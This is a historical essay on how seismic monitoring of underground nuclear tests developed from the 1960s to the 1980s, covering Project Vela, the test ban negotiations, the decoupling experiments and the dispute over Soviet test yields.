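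Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Hotel with satellites to detect tests in space, and Vela Sierra with ground instruments to detect tests at high altitude. Uniform's most lasting product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, built by the US Coast and Geodetic Survey. In Technical Working Group II the two sides had argued over readings from different and often uncalibrated instruments. The Survey gave stations around the world identical seismographs that recorded continuously on photographic paper in a common format, so researchers could directly compare amplitudes measured in different countries.

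Engineers installed the first set of instruments in 1961, and 52 sets were in place by the following year. The network eventually grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Its records of earthquakes helped establish the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. The network had a large gap where the United States most needed data, because the Eastern Bloc countries declined to take part, as did China, France and the French-speaking countries of Africa.

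The United States presented the network to host countries as a contribution to basic seismology and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose. A newsletter sent to the stations promoted the scientific benefits and printed a map showing no stations in the Soviet Union. But the military connection was no secret among American scientists. Romney, who worked for the Air Force, co-wrote the 1960 notice in *Science* offering the equipment, and Bates openly listed the instruments for a worldwide network among Vela Uniform's purchases. A foreign seismologist who read the American journals could have worked out who was funding the network, but not necessarily that its records were also meant for surveillance.

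Vela's planners decided to build seven small seismic arrays in the United States to the Geneva experts' specifications, explicitly to detect Soviet tests. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect an event of magnitude 4, which American scientists then equated with 1 kt, from more than 3,200 km away. Identification still seemed unreliable below about 5 kt. Placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. Researchers found that filtering an array's combined records helped considerably, and that seismometers on the ocean floor could give useful data.

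In March 1960, Project Cowboy set off chemical explosives in underground cavities. The results supported the decoupling theory but pointed to a smaller reduction in the seismic signal than the theoretical factor of 300. Vela also planned nuclear explosions, but these conflicted with the testing moratorium, and the Soviets objected that the United States might use them to develop weapons. The suspicion had some basis, since the Defense Department planned to attach weapons-effects experiments to the seismic shots. The two governments could not agree on safeguards, and the United States postponed the nuclear shots indefinitely.

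Project Dribble was meant to settle the question of decoupling with six explosions, some in cavities and some packed tightly in rock. It stopped for lack of money and resumed in September 1962 with plans to dig a cavity large enough for a 100-ton device, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that a decoupled test would be hard to carry out, even for a state that didn't need to hide the digging.

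Vela Hotel launched its first pair of satellites in October 1963, two months after the treaty was signed. *Vela*, a short history by DARPA, ARPA's successor, instead puts the launch three days after the signing, which would be 8 August. Accounts of the instruments also differ. DARPA's history mentions optical and electromagnetic sensors for explosions in the atmosphere, while the encyclopedia article *Project Vela* describes detectors for X-rays, neutrons and gamma rays from explosions in space.

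### Gnome and the earthquake count

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 10 December the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt device, in salt in New Mexico. Extrapolating from Cowboy, scientists had expected an explosion packed tightly in salt to produce a signal about 40% as large as the same explosion in tuff. If signal size is roughly proportional to yield, Gnome should have produced about a quarter of the signal from Logan, the 5 kt Hardtack explosion in tuff. Instead, its signal was significantly larger than Logan's, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded it. This gave American scientists their first clear sign that the relation between magnitude and yield could vary greatly between regions.

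Seismologists tried to locate the Gnome explosion using tables of how long waves take to travel a given distance, but the test revealed that waves cross the crust at different speeds in different regions. The resulting error was so large that the true site lay outside a 200 square kilometre area around the calculated position. The calculated depth was about 130 km, although the device had been only about 350 metres down.

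These mistakes bore directly on the negotiations. In February 1960 Tsarapkin had proposed that inspectors could visit an event only if stations had located it to within 200 square kilometres, and that any event deeper than 60 km would count as an earthquake. Under those rules a real nuclear explosion would have been exempt from inspection. Seismologists could correct for regional differences once they had recorded an explosion at a known place in the region, but they had no such recordings for most of the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales report that the result undid much of the confidence that seismic monitoring had gained.

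Other explosions gave more encouraging results. On 2 February 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test in East Kazakhstan the same day it took place, and estimated its yield at 40 to 50 kt. In May several of the new standardized stations recorded a French test in Algeria. Supporters of a ban welcomed the quick detection of the Soviet test, but few if any of them knew that six of the new stations had already recorded an earlier Soviet test, of magnitude 4.8, in October 1961. Analysts apparently recognised that explosion as nuclear, but it did not appear widely on lists of Soviet tests until the 1980s.

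The result that mattered most in Geneva was a much lower estimate, based on newer data, of the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The old estimates were extrapolated from records of only two years, 1932 and 1936.

| Shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union | Old estimate | Revised, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | about 40 |
| Above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | about 170 |

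*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the American earthquake figures and that even some Air Force scientists doubted them. Vela paid for better data, but the Air Force had classified the earlier work so highly that most seismologists could not check the data the government already had. As a result, the error took several years to come to light.

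### From twenty inspections to seven

The new results reached Kennedy in July 1962, and for several days his advisers argued over what to do with them. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) includes a transcript of the meeting Kennedy taped on 1 August. Kennedy said he understood that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, now thought six inspections a year would protect American interests, rather than the 12 to 20 the United States had been demanding. The advisers also discussed replacing the Geneva network of 180 stations with about 80, of which only 25 would be seismic. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, said the larger network would cost $3 billion to build and half a billion a year to run, with a staff of 35,000. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said these figures had "never been very hard".

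John McCone, the director of central intelligence, pointed out that Vela had been meant to lower or remove the 4.75 threshold, below which underground tests would have stayed legal. He noted that the United States had already dropped the threshold from its proposals that spring, before the new data arrived, and now wanted to use that data to justify a smaller network. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, said there had been no scientific breakthrough, only some improvement in detection from outside the Soviet Union. He recalled the Conference of Experts and called himself a member of the "once-burnt, twice-shy club".

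American demands for inspections nevertheless kept falling, while the Soviet offer went up and down.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | about 20 a year | no number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20, then fewer | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| July 1963 | a last attempt at a full ban | none |

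By August 1962, Vela data suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. In February 1960 the United States had proposed inspecting 30 per cent of such events, which would now have meant three to five inspections a year, close to the Soviet figure. This comparison favours the Soviet offer, because the United States also wanted to police smaller explosions, and smaller earthquakes were far more numerous. Still, the new earthquake data could justify most of the reduction in American demands.

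Khrushchev's offer of late 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American records, describes two informal talks between Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions without earthquakes, and his aide confirmed this. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer. Kennedy corrected the number, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower one.

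Khrushchev also hoped that sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed black boxes, would help replace inspectors. American and Soviet scientists had suggested them at a Pugwash conference. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told him that inspections would still be needed with the boxes because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes. In talks that ended on 31 January 1963, the United States indicated that it might accept as few as seven boxes, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

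Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered going below seven inspections, to six or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, but they had not. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* also lists disagreements over the size of the area to be searched, the nationality of the inspectors, and the kind of event that would justify a visit.

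### Moscow, July 1963

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One was a comprehensive ban with inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Soviet Union rejected both, objecting to the inspections in the first and to continued underground testing in the second. In October the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want an agreement. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban limited to the three environments, without the moratorium on underground tests that he had previously demanded.

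Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to seek a comprehensive ban and to settle for a limited one if necessary. When talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would allow no inspections, not even the two or three it had offered before. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told that they were all unavailable. The negotiators turned to the draft of a limited treaty and finished within ten days.

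The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. The State Department's records and the National Archives both give these dates. Richards and Zavales put the Senate vote on 29 September and entry into force on 11 October. Burr and Montford say Kennedy completed ratification on 5 October, two days before the official date.

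The treaty has no provisions for inspection, control posts or an international commission, so each party would rely on its own instruments, or National Technical Means. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all test explosions, and its first article states that the limited ban does not prejudice a later treaty covering underground tests. At a meeting on 21 July about how Congress would react, McCone had urged the negotiators to remove every reference to underground tests (U.S. Department of State, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1963).

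### Why underground tests stayed legal

Many accounts trace the exclusion of underground tests to doubts about seismology. Barth writes that the two governments settled for a limited treaty because they had failed to agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground explosions. Richards and Zavales argue that the perceived weakness of seismic monitoring did much to prevent a full ban.

In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, estimated that the monitoring system in the draft comprehensive treaty could detect explosions as small as 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff, but only those of 10 to 20 kt or larger in loose alluvium. In March 1963 Romney gave Congress similar figures and said that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200, though nobody had tested that factor with a nuclear explosion. American officials had reason to worry about missing tests, although scientists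 later judged that the officials had underrated their ability to detect them.

The ban on tests in space suggests that the treaty could cover a kind of test even if it was hard to detect. Nitze's panel had also found that explosions in space would be hard to detect, and the first Vela satellites were not yet in orbit when the three governments signed. The Senate accepted the ban on space tests anyway. According to the State Department's later account, both sides agreed that their existing systems could police all three environments, a more confident view than Nitze's panel had taken a year earlier. The Americans believed that monitoring underground tests required foreigners on Soviet soil, which monitoring space did not.

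Another explanation is that the dispute over inspections on Soviet territory and opposition in Washington would have prevented a full ban whatever the seismologists found. The Soviet half is well supported. Between 1961 and 1963 the Soviet offer went from three inspections to none, back to two or three, and then to none again, even as detection improved. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better American seismographs could not have removed that worry, and a smaller inspection quota would have reduced it only a little.

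The evidence on the American side is mixed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only vigorous testing "in all environments" would keep the United States ahead in nuclear weapons. Better monitoring could not meet this objection, because the Chiefs wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union complied with a ban. Bundy had warned at the meeting of 1 August 1962 that a country could obey a ban while keeping its weapons laboratories running and preparing a large series of tests for the day it withdrew. Kennedy answered that this was an argument against any test ban.

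Congress was another obstacle. In July 1962 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Henry Jackson wrote to Kennedy with concerns about the American position, according to a list of documents from the U.S. Department of State. Senator Richard Russell accepted that the Vela results could justify fewer inspections but said he would fight any treaty that gave up international supervision of the control posts. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive treaty would have lacked the votes even if the Soviet Union had accepted an inspection quota.

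The limited treaty needed 66 of the 99 votes cast, so Kennedy would have lost if fifteen senators had switched from yes to no. Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* records that on 23 September the Senate had rejected, by 76 votes to 16, a reservation by John Tower of Texas that would have delayed the treaty until it included adequate on-site inspections. We can infer little from that vote about support for a comprehensive ban, because most senators saw no need for inspections under a treaty that left underground tests alone. Senator Stuart Symington, who defended the limited treaty, drew the same distinction in the Congressional Record (1963), calling the comprehensive proposal "far different" because it had depended on inspection to supervise underground testing.

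The dispute over inspection grew out of the doubts about seismology. Analysts could not tell small explosions from earthquakes by first motion alone, so the United States wanted to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to accept them. A reliable way to identify explosions from a distance would have removed most of the American case for inspection. At the August meeting Bundy asked John McCloy, Kennedy's former disarmament adviser, whether he would still want inspections if instruments could settle the matter without them. McCloy replied that his concern was verification, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, agreed that the purpose of inspection was to provide assurance. With such instruments, an agreement with Khrushchev might have been possible. The Chiefs would still have opposed a comprehensive ban, so it seems unlikely that better seismology alone would have produced one in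 1963. But without it the two governments had little chance of even agreeing on a text to submit to the Senate.

### The military's conditions

General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that their support for the limited treaty depended on four safeguards. The United States had to carry on an extensive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and improve its ability to monitor the treaty and detect violations. Kennedy supported these conditions in private talks with the Chiefs. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the Chiefs' testimony had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

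The monitoring condition gave detection research political support even without progress towards a comprehensive ban. The Berkner Panel had proposed the research to rescue a treaty banning underground tests. After 1963 the military wanted better monitoring as protection under a treaty that allowed underground tests, and the United States also needed to follow the Soviet weapons programme, which had moved underground. In August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground tests. Seismologists would soon have many more explosions to study than the few the negotiators had relied on.

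## 1963 to 1973: earthquakes and explosions are told apart, and no treaty follows

The Limited Test Ban Treaty sent American and Soviet testing underground, which gave seismologists the underground explosions to study that they had lacked during the Geneva negotiations. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963, about one a week. They conclude that monitoring improved most through the practical work of following these tests, and less through the earlier negotiations.

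The new records showed that first motion could not reliably identify explosions. A P-wave often emerges gradually from background noise, so an analyst cannot tell whether the ground first moved up or down. In 1962 Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, suggested looking for what he called the "lonesome P", a strong P-wave with no S-wave. Distant records of nuclear explosions often showed this pattern, which was unusual for an earthquake. But distant stations recorded S-waves from many explosions, so this sign was unreliable too.

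### Comparing body waves with surface waves

The method that worked relies on surface waves. An explosion releases its energy from a small volume of rock in a fraction of a second, so it tends to produce short, rapid waves. In an earthquake, the slip spreads along a fault and takes longer, so it tends to produce long, slow ones. An earthquake therefore usually produces much larger surface waves than an explosion with P-waves of the same size.

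To use this difference, analysts measure both magnitudes of an event, mb from its P-wave and Ms from the slower surface waves. They average the readings from several stations and plot the event on a graph of Ms against mb. Known earthquakes cluster around one line and known explosions around a lower one, and analysts classify a new event by the line it falls near. Because the method compares only the sizes of the waves, it still works if a few wires at a station are swapped, which would reverse a first motion.

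In June 1963, James Brune and two colleagues published some of the earliest evidence that surface waves could help tell explosions from earthquakes. They studied more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in the California-Nevada region. Among events whose short-period regional waves were the same size, most earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from an explosion. The Moscow talks opened six weeks later, too soon for the finding to affect them. The finding also depended on recordings made close to the events, which the United States did not have for Soviet territory.

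Two other seismologists, Liebermann and Pomeroy, applied the idea to magnitudes that distant stations could measure. They found that an underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb should have had an Ms of about 6.1. The explosion's surface waves were therefore about 160 times smaller. The gap of 2.2 units was far wider than the one Brune's group had found, but one explosion is not enough to establish how typical that gap is. In 1967 Liebermann and Pomeroy used the method to correctly classify two events in southern Algeria as explosions, an easy case because France had been testing there.

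*Identification of earthquakes and explosions by use of teleseismic data* (Evernden, 1969) set out criteria, based on the same contrast between short and long waves, that separated explosions from shallow continental earthquakes by about a factor of ten. A 1971 study by Lambert and Alexander then compared explosions at the Nevada Test Site with earthquakes in Nevada, so that both sets of waves had crossed similar rock. At the same short-wave magnitude (mb), the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger, a gap of 0.8 magnitude units. The gap showed no sign of closing below mb 4, roughly the size of a 1 kt explosion in Nevada. If it had closed, the method would have been useless for small tests. The study did not become public until several years later.

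The method works only if the surface waves are large enough to measure, and at small magnitudes an explosion's surface waves are lost in the noise before those of an earthquake with the same mb. Israelsson (1971), using recordings from Hagfors in Sweden, reported that comparing Ms with mb appeared to separate the two sources best but was "severely limited" by this problem. If an earthquake of the measured mb should have produced surface waves well above the noise and none appear, analysts can infer that the event was probably an explosion. For very small events, an earthquake's surface waves would also be lost in the noise, so their absence does not help identify the source.

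Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves and can resemble explosions, but their depth rules them out as explosions. Waves from a large earthquake elsewhere can hide those of a smaller event. The method also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

Swedish researchers also tried to identify explosions from features of the P-wave, such as its complexity, meaning how long and irregular the motion is after the first pulse. Israelsson reported that around 90 per cent of explosions were correctly identified, with false alarms from a few per cent of earthquakes, mostly deep ones. That rate would be a burden worldwide, since 3 per cent of the 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year would produce 225 false alarms, although checking their depth would remove most of them.

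### The large arrays in Montana and Norway

Vela's standardized network of single stations could not detect and identify small tests well enough, so ARPA turned to very large arrays. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian institute that ran one of these arrays, describes how ARPA built the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana in 1965, with 525 sensors spread over 200 km. ARPA assumed that a few such arrays could monitor the whole globe.

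The second large array was in south-eastern Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet events. The United States and Norway signed an agreement in June 1968, and the array, known as NORSAR, was complete in 1970. It had 22 groups of instruments spread over 110 km, and each group had six short-period seismometers and a long-period one for surface waves. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly, and the Soviet seismologist Ivan Passechnik spoke at a seminar there in 1971.

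A committee of Nordic scientists estimated in 1967 that an array like LASA could lower the detection threshold by as much as 1.5 magnitude units compared with a single seismometer. The rule that noise falls with the square root of the number of instruments gives a similar figure. LASA's 525 sensors would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 23, or 1.4 magnitude units. NORSAR's 132 short-period sensors would give about 1.1 units.

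The Norwegian array helped identify events mainly through its long-period instruments. Filson and Bungum (1972), in *Initial Discrimination Results from the Norwegian Seismic Array*, used it to compare Ms with mb for events in central Asia and western Russia, mostly by detecting and measuring weak surface waves. They added up the records of many sensors and also used matched filtering, which searches a noisy record for the wave shape that an event should produce.

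The array also helped correct the count of small earthquakes. It measured lower magnitudes for weak events than the worldwide network, which overestimated them. In 1976 Ringdal published a statistical correction, which Ringdal and colleagues say reduced the estimated number of earthquakes above magnitude 4 by a factor of ten. However, the estimate has fallen less than threefold since 1959, according to the totals that Richards and Zavales give.

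Ringdal and colleagues put spending on Vela Uniform by 1970 at about $450 million, more than twice the $202 million that the National Research Council counted for seismology.

### Salmon and Sterling

Project Dribble, the stalled Vela experiment on decoupling, got its cavity from a nuclear explosion. In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a 5.3 kt device packed tightly in a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity about 17 m in radius. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside the cavity. Seismologists could then compare a muffled explosion with an ordinary one at the same place, recorded through the same rock.

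In a 2012 review, the National Research Council put the reduction in signal at a factor of about 72, with an uncertainty of 8. A computer calculation made just before the test had predicted about 125. Sterling therefore confirmed that decoupling worked and was a more serious problem than the Berkner Panel had expected, but also showed that the early figures of 200 and 300 were too high.

Even this one test was hard to interpret. The first analysis found that its waves began to weaken at a frequency near 10 cycles per second, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited*, a later study of the original records, found that the first analysis had not properly allowed for noise, and that the test agreed almost perfectly with theory.

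People soon applied the factor of 70 to explosions of any size, and claimed that a 70 kt test could pass for one of 1 kt. The National Research Council rejects this claim, because nobody could fully decouple 70 kt and the modern monitoring network would detect 1 kt anyway. A cavity that is too small for its explosion gives only part of the reduction. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kt in a very large salt cavity that an earlier 64 kt explosion had left at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The signal fell by a factor of only 12 to 15, although computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had predicted 50 to 65. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test.

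There is even less evidence for other kinds of rock. Sterling and Azgir were both in salt, one of the few materials in which a cavity made by a nuclear explosion is likely to stay open for months or years. The United States fired one small device in a cavity in soft rock in Nevada in 1985, but specialists disagree about how much the cavity reduced the signal. The reduction also depends on frequency. Calculations for a 10 kt explosion give a factor of about 70 for low-frequency waves but only about 15 at ten cycles per second, so stations close enough to record high-frequency waves lose less of the signal.

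Most of this evidence came after 1973. Until then, the only nuclear measurement of decoupling came from one test of less than half a kiloton, and officials who worried about larger decoupled explosions had no experimental results at that scale.

### How good monitoring had become

Richards and Zavales (1996) conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They rely partly on a later study in which Lynn Sykes and two colleagues examined events of mb 4.5 and above. Sykes's group could identify 90 per cent of these as earthquakes because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out at sea, and all the others by comparing Ms with mb. The standardized network's signals were good enough for this, but the network would have needed more stations to detect events across Eurasia.

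Monitoring down to magnitude 4.5 would have been enough to police the treaty the United States proposed in 1960, which left underground tests below 4.75 legal, but not the comprehensive treaty it proposed in 1962, which had no such threshold. The formulas for the two test sites put an explosion of magnitude 4.5 at about 5 kt in Nevada but little more than 1 kt at Semipalatinsk, and the yield could be much higher in loose alluvium. Paul Nitze's panel found in 1962 that the Soviet Union could study most of the important principles of weapons design in tests too small for the proposed network to detect.

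Demonstrating the capability also took time. Officials in the late 1960s did not have the Nevada comparison of 1971, and Sykes's group did not publish its count until 1983. Richards and Zavales's claim that advisers underrated monitoring in 1963 is better supported, because the advisers' estimates of earthquake numbers and of the network's sensitivity were too pessimistic.

Judging from the performance of other networks, Richards and Zavales also think the unbuilt Geneva network of about 170 posts would have monitored the world down to mb 3, when the stated American goal was mb 4. An mb 3 signal is ten times smaller and, by the same formulas, corresponds to a yield roughly twenty times smaller. But that estimate depends on arrays on Soviet territory, which the two governments never agreed on.

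Seismologists reached a similar judgment at the time. Specialists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, wrote *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions*, which appeared in 1969 under the name of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), they found that explosions of 10 kt or more were easy to detect anywhere and that those of 1 to 10 kt were detectable in most regions. Smaller ones were difficult to detect, especially if decoupled. The specialists envisaged a network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

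At Geneva in 1959 the scientists had divided by nationality, yet Frank Press and Ivan Passechnik both belonged to the SIPRI group. Agreement was easier for its members because they were not negotiating and had ten more years of data. Brune reviewed the group's study in *Seismic methods for monitoring underground nuclear explosions* (1969) and called it "optimistic" and competent. He complained that the scientific discussion used magnitudes while the consensus statement gave only yields.

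Some larger events remained puzzling. ScienceBlog's *Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban* reports a study in which Sykes reviewed the 72 seismic events since 1960 that scientists or the media had found hard to identify. Those from around 1970 had magnitudes of 4.3 to 5.6, and by the Semipalatinsk formula a magnitude 5.6 explosion would have a yield of about 34 kt. Seventy-two events in 42 years are very few, but a government deciding whether to accuse another of cheating would still have to explain each one.

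### Why no full ban followed

On 1 May 1973 a Senate subcommittee considered a resolution urging President Nixon to suspend underground testing for as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and to propose a permanent ban. The hearing record, *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1973), includes the administration's reply. The State Department wrote that it favoured an "adequately verified" ban but that some problems remained, including low-magnitude events, "anomalous" events, "mixed" events and clandestine testing.

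The gaps were real, and the seismologists acknowledged them. But nobody had said how small the gaps would have to become, so the administration could keep making this objection however much the science improved.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who introduced the resolution, told the hearing that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had seriously pursued a ban in more than 600 meetings of the Geneva disarmament conference. He said the United States had carried out at least 249 underground tests and the Soviet Union at least 77, and that the United States had spent more than $2.7 billion on testing in ten years. That is about $270 million a year, compared with ARPA's 1973 seismic research budget of $12 million.

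The Joint Chiefs had made a vigorous programme of underground testing a condition of their support for the 1963 treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both still developing new warheads. Kennedy argued that a halt to testing would make it much harder for the Soviet Union to field missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target. This gave the Soviet Union, which was trying to catch up, a reason to refuse.

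Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in Moscow in May 1972 that the obstacle to a ban was "the debate about inspection". This explanation carries some weight because seismologists could not yet rule out small or decoupled tests from a distance, and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections in 1963. But the American government's research choices suggest that verification was not the main obstacle. If decoupling had been the main obstacle, more tests like Sterling would have been an obvious next step. The National Research Council found that the United States never gave such experiments priority or funding except at very small yields. The wish to keep testing seems the better explanation, although doubts about verification made that wish easier to defend.

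Experts met again at the Geneva conference on 10 July 1973. Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy submitted papers on research programmes, magnitudes and ways of telling explosions from earthquakes. Console, who took part, recounts that Israelsson and another Swedish researcher, Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments, and the conference set one up in 1976.

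Meanwhile, American funding was shrinking. The National Research Council lists ARPA's annual budgets for seismic research and array development, which exclude the Air Force's monitoring operations.

| Year | ARPA seismic budget | Developments |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $31 million | NORSAR is complete; ARPA says most of its research goals there will be met by mid-1972 |
| 1971 | $20 million | NORSAR begins full operation |
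| 1972 | $19 million | ARPA drops the idea of closing NORSAR, citing promising signs of a test ban |
| 1973 | $12 million | Senate hearing and Geneva expert meeting |
| 1976 | $12 million | ARPA proposes cutting NORSAR from 22 groups of instruments to three, and the two sides settle on seven |
| 1979 | $8 million | Lowest budget of the decade |

American prices nearly doubled during the decade, so the fall was steeper in real terms. Part of it was to be expected, because the large arrays were finished and ARPA had moved on to a worldwide network of single stations. Universities still received about $6 million a year, so most of the cut fell on arrays and other systems. The reversal over NORSAR in 1972 shows that the prospect of a treaty could still affect funding. Yet the budget reached its lowest point in 1979, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive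 ban and needed research on seismic stations inside one another's territory.

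## 1974 to 1990: the dispute over the size of Soviet tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground testing, but they set the limit so high that detecting violations was no longer the difficulty. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July, banning weapon tests above 150 kt. An explosion of that size in East Kazakhstan has a body-wave magnitude of about 6.1 and moves the ground about forty times as much as an event of magnitude 4.5, which seismologists could already identify. To check compliance, seismologists had to measure the size of each explosion, and they had no Soviet test of known yield for comparison.

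### Choosing 150 kilotons

*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator's memoir, recounts that the delegation left the yield limit to the two leaders. The negotiator expected them to choose a limit between 100 and 300 kt, because one that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries.

According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt, and raised the offer. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that the United States chose 150 kt because it did the least harm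 to the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since the largest Nevada tests had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could still fire far larger devices on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

The treaty did not take effect until 31 March 1976. The delay gave negotiators time for a companion treaty, which applied the same limit to single explosions for purposes such as excavation. It also gave both sides almost two years to test new warheads at full yield, which for the American ones was two to seven times the limit.

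The 1974 protocol addressed the lack of known yields by requiring each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after the treaty was ratified. President Carter, who took office in 1977, withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a total ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to approval. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

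### Why a legal test could look three times too large

American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the magnitudes of P-waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, using a formula fitted to American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Both places lie over hot mantle. An explosion of the same yield produces a larger magnitude over the cooler mantle of East Kazakhstan, a difference seismologists call magnitude bias.

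The formulas for Semipalatinsk and Nevada given in the first section show how much this matters. As an illustration, take a Soviet test exactly at the limit:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.08

An analyst who read this magnitude with the Nevada formula would get:

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so Y is about 470 kt

A legal test would seem to have three times the permitted yield. Both formulas date from after the treaty, so nobody made this exact calculation in 1976. The National Research Council quotes another pair, which gives about 420 kt.

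The United States had seen this problem before the treaty. In 1965 it fired Longshot, an 80 kt device, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt. To correct for the bias, analysts subtract a fixed amount from the magnitude before applying the formula. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the disputed values for this correction, and the last column applies each one to the illustration.

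| Correction | Where it comes from | Apparent yield of a 150 kt Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| None | American practice before 1977 | about 470 kt |
| 0.2 | American practice from 1977 | about 260 kt |
| 0.35 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Novaya Zemlya | about 170 kt |
| 0.40 | The least that the evidence of 1977 supported for Semipalatinsk | about 150 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | about 130 kt |

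Changing the correction by 0.05 changes the estimated yield by about 15 per cent, so a small disagreement among seismologists could determine whether a test appeared to exceed the legal limit.

### The correction of 1977

As soon as the treaty took effect, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring nuclear tests, began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data indicated.

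Accounts differ on why the government chose 0.2. Evernden had set out the evidence for a larger value in a 1977 report to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He and Marsh wrote that the government chose 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat" and never gave its reasons. Van der Vink and Paine write that the panel wanted to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet explosions. That is a sensible aim for anyone afraid of missing a violation, but a value chosen this way will also make some legal tests look illegal. American officials later used the 0.2 value as evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

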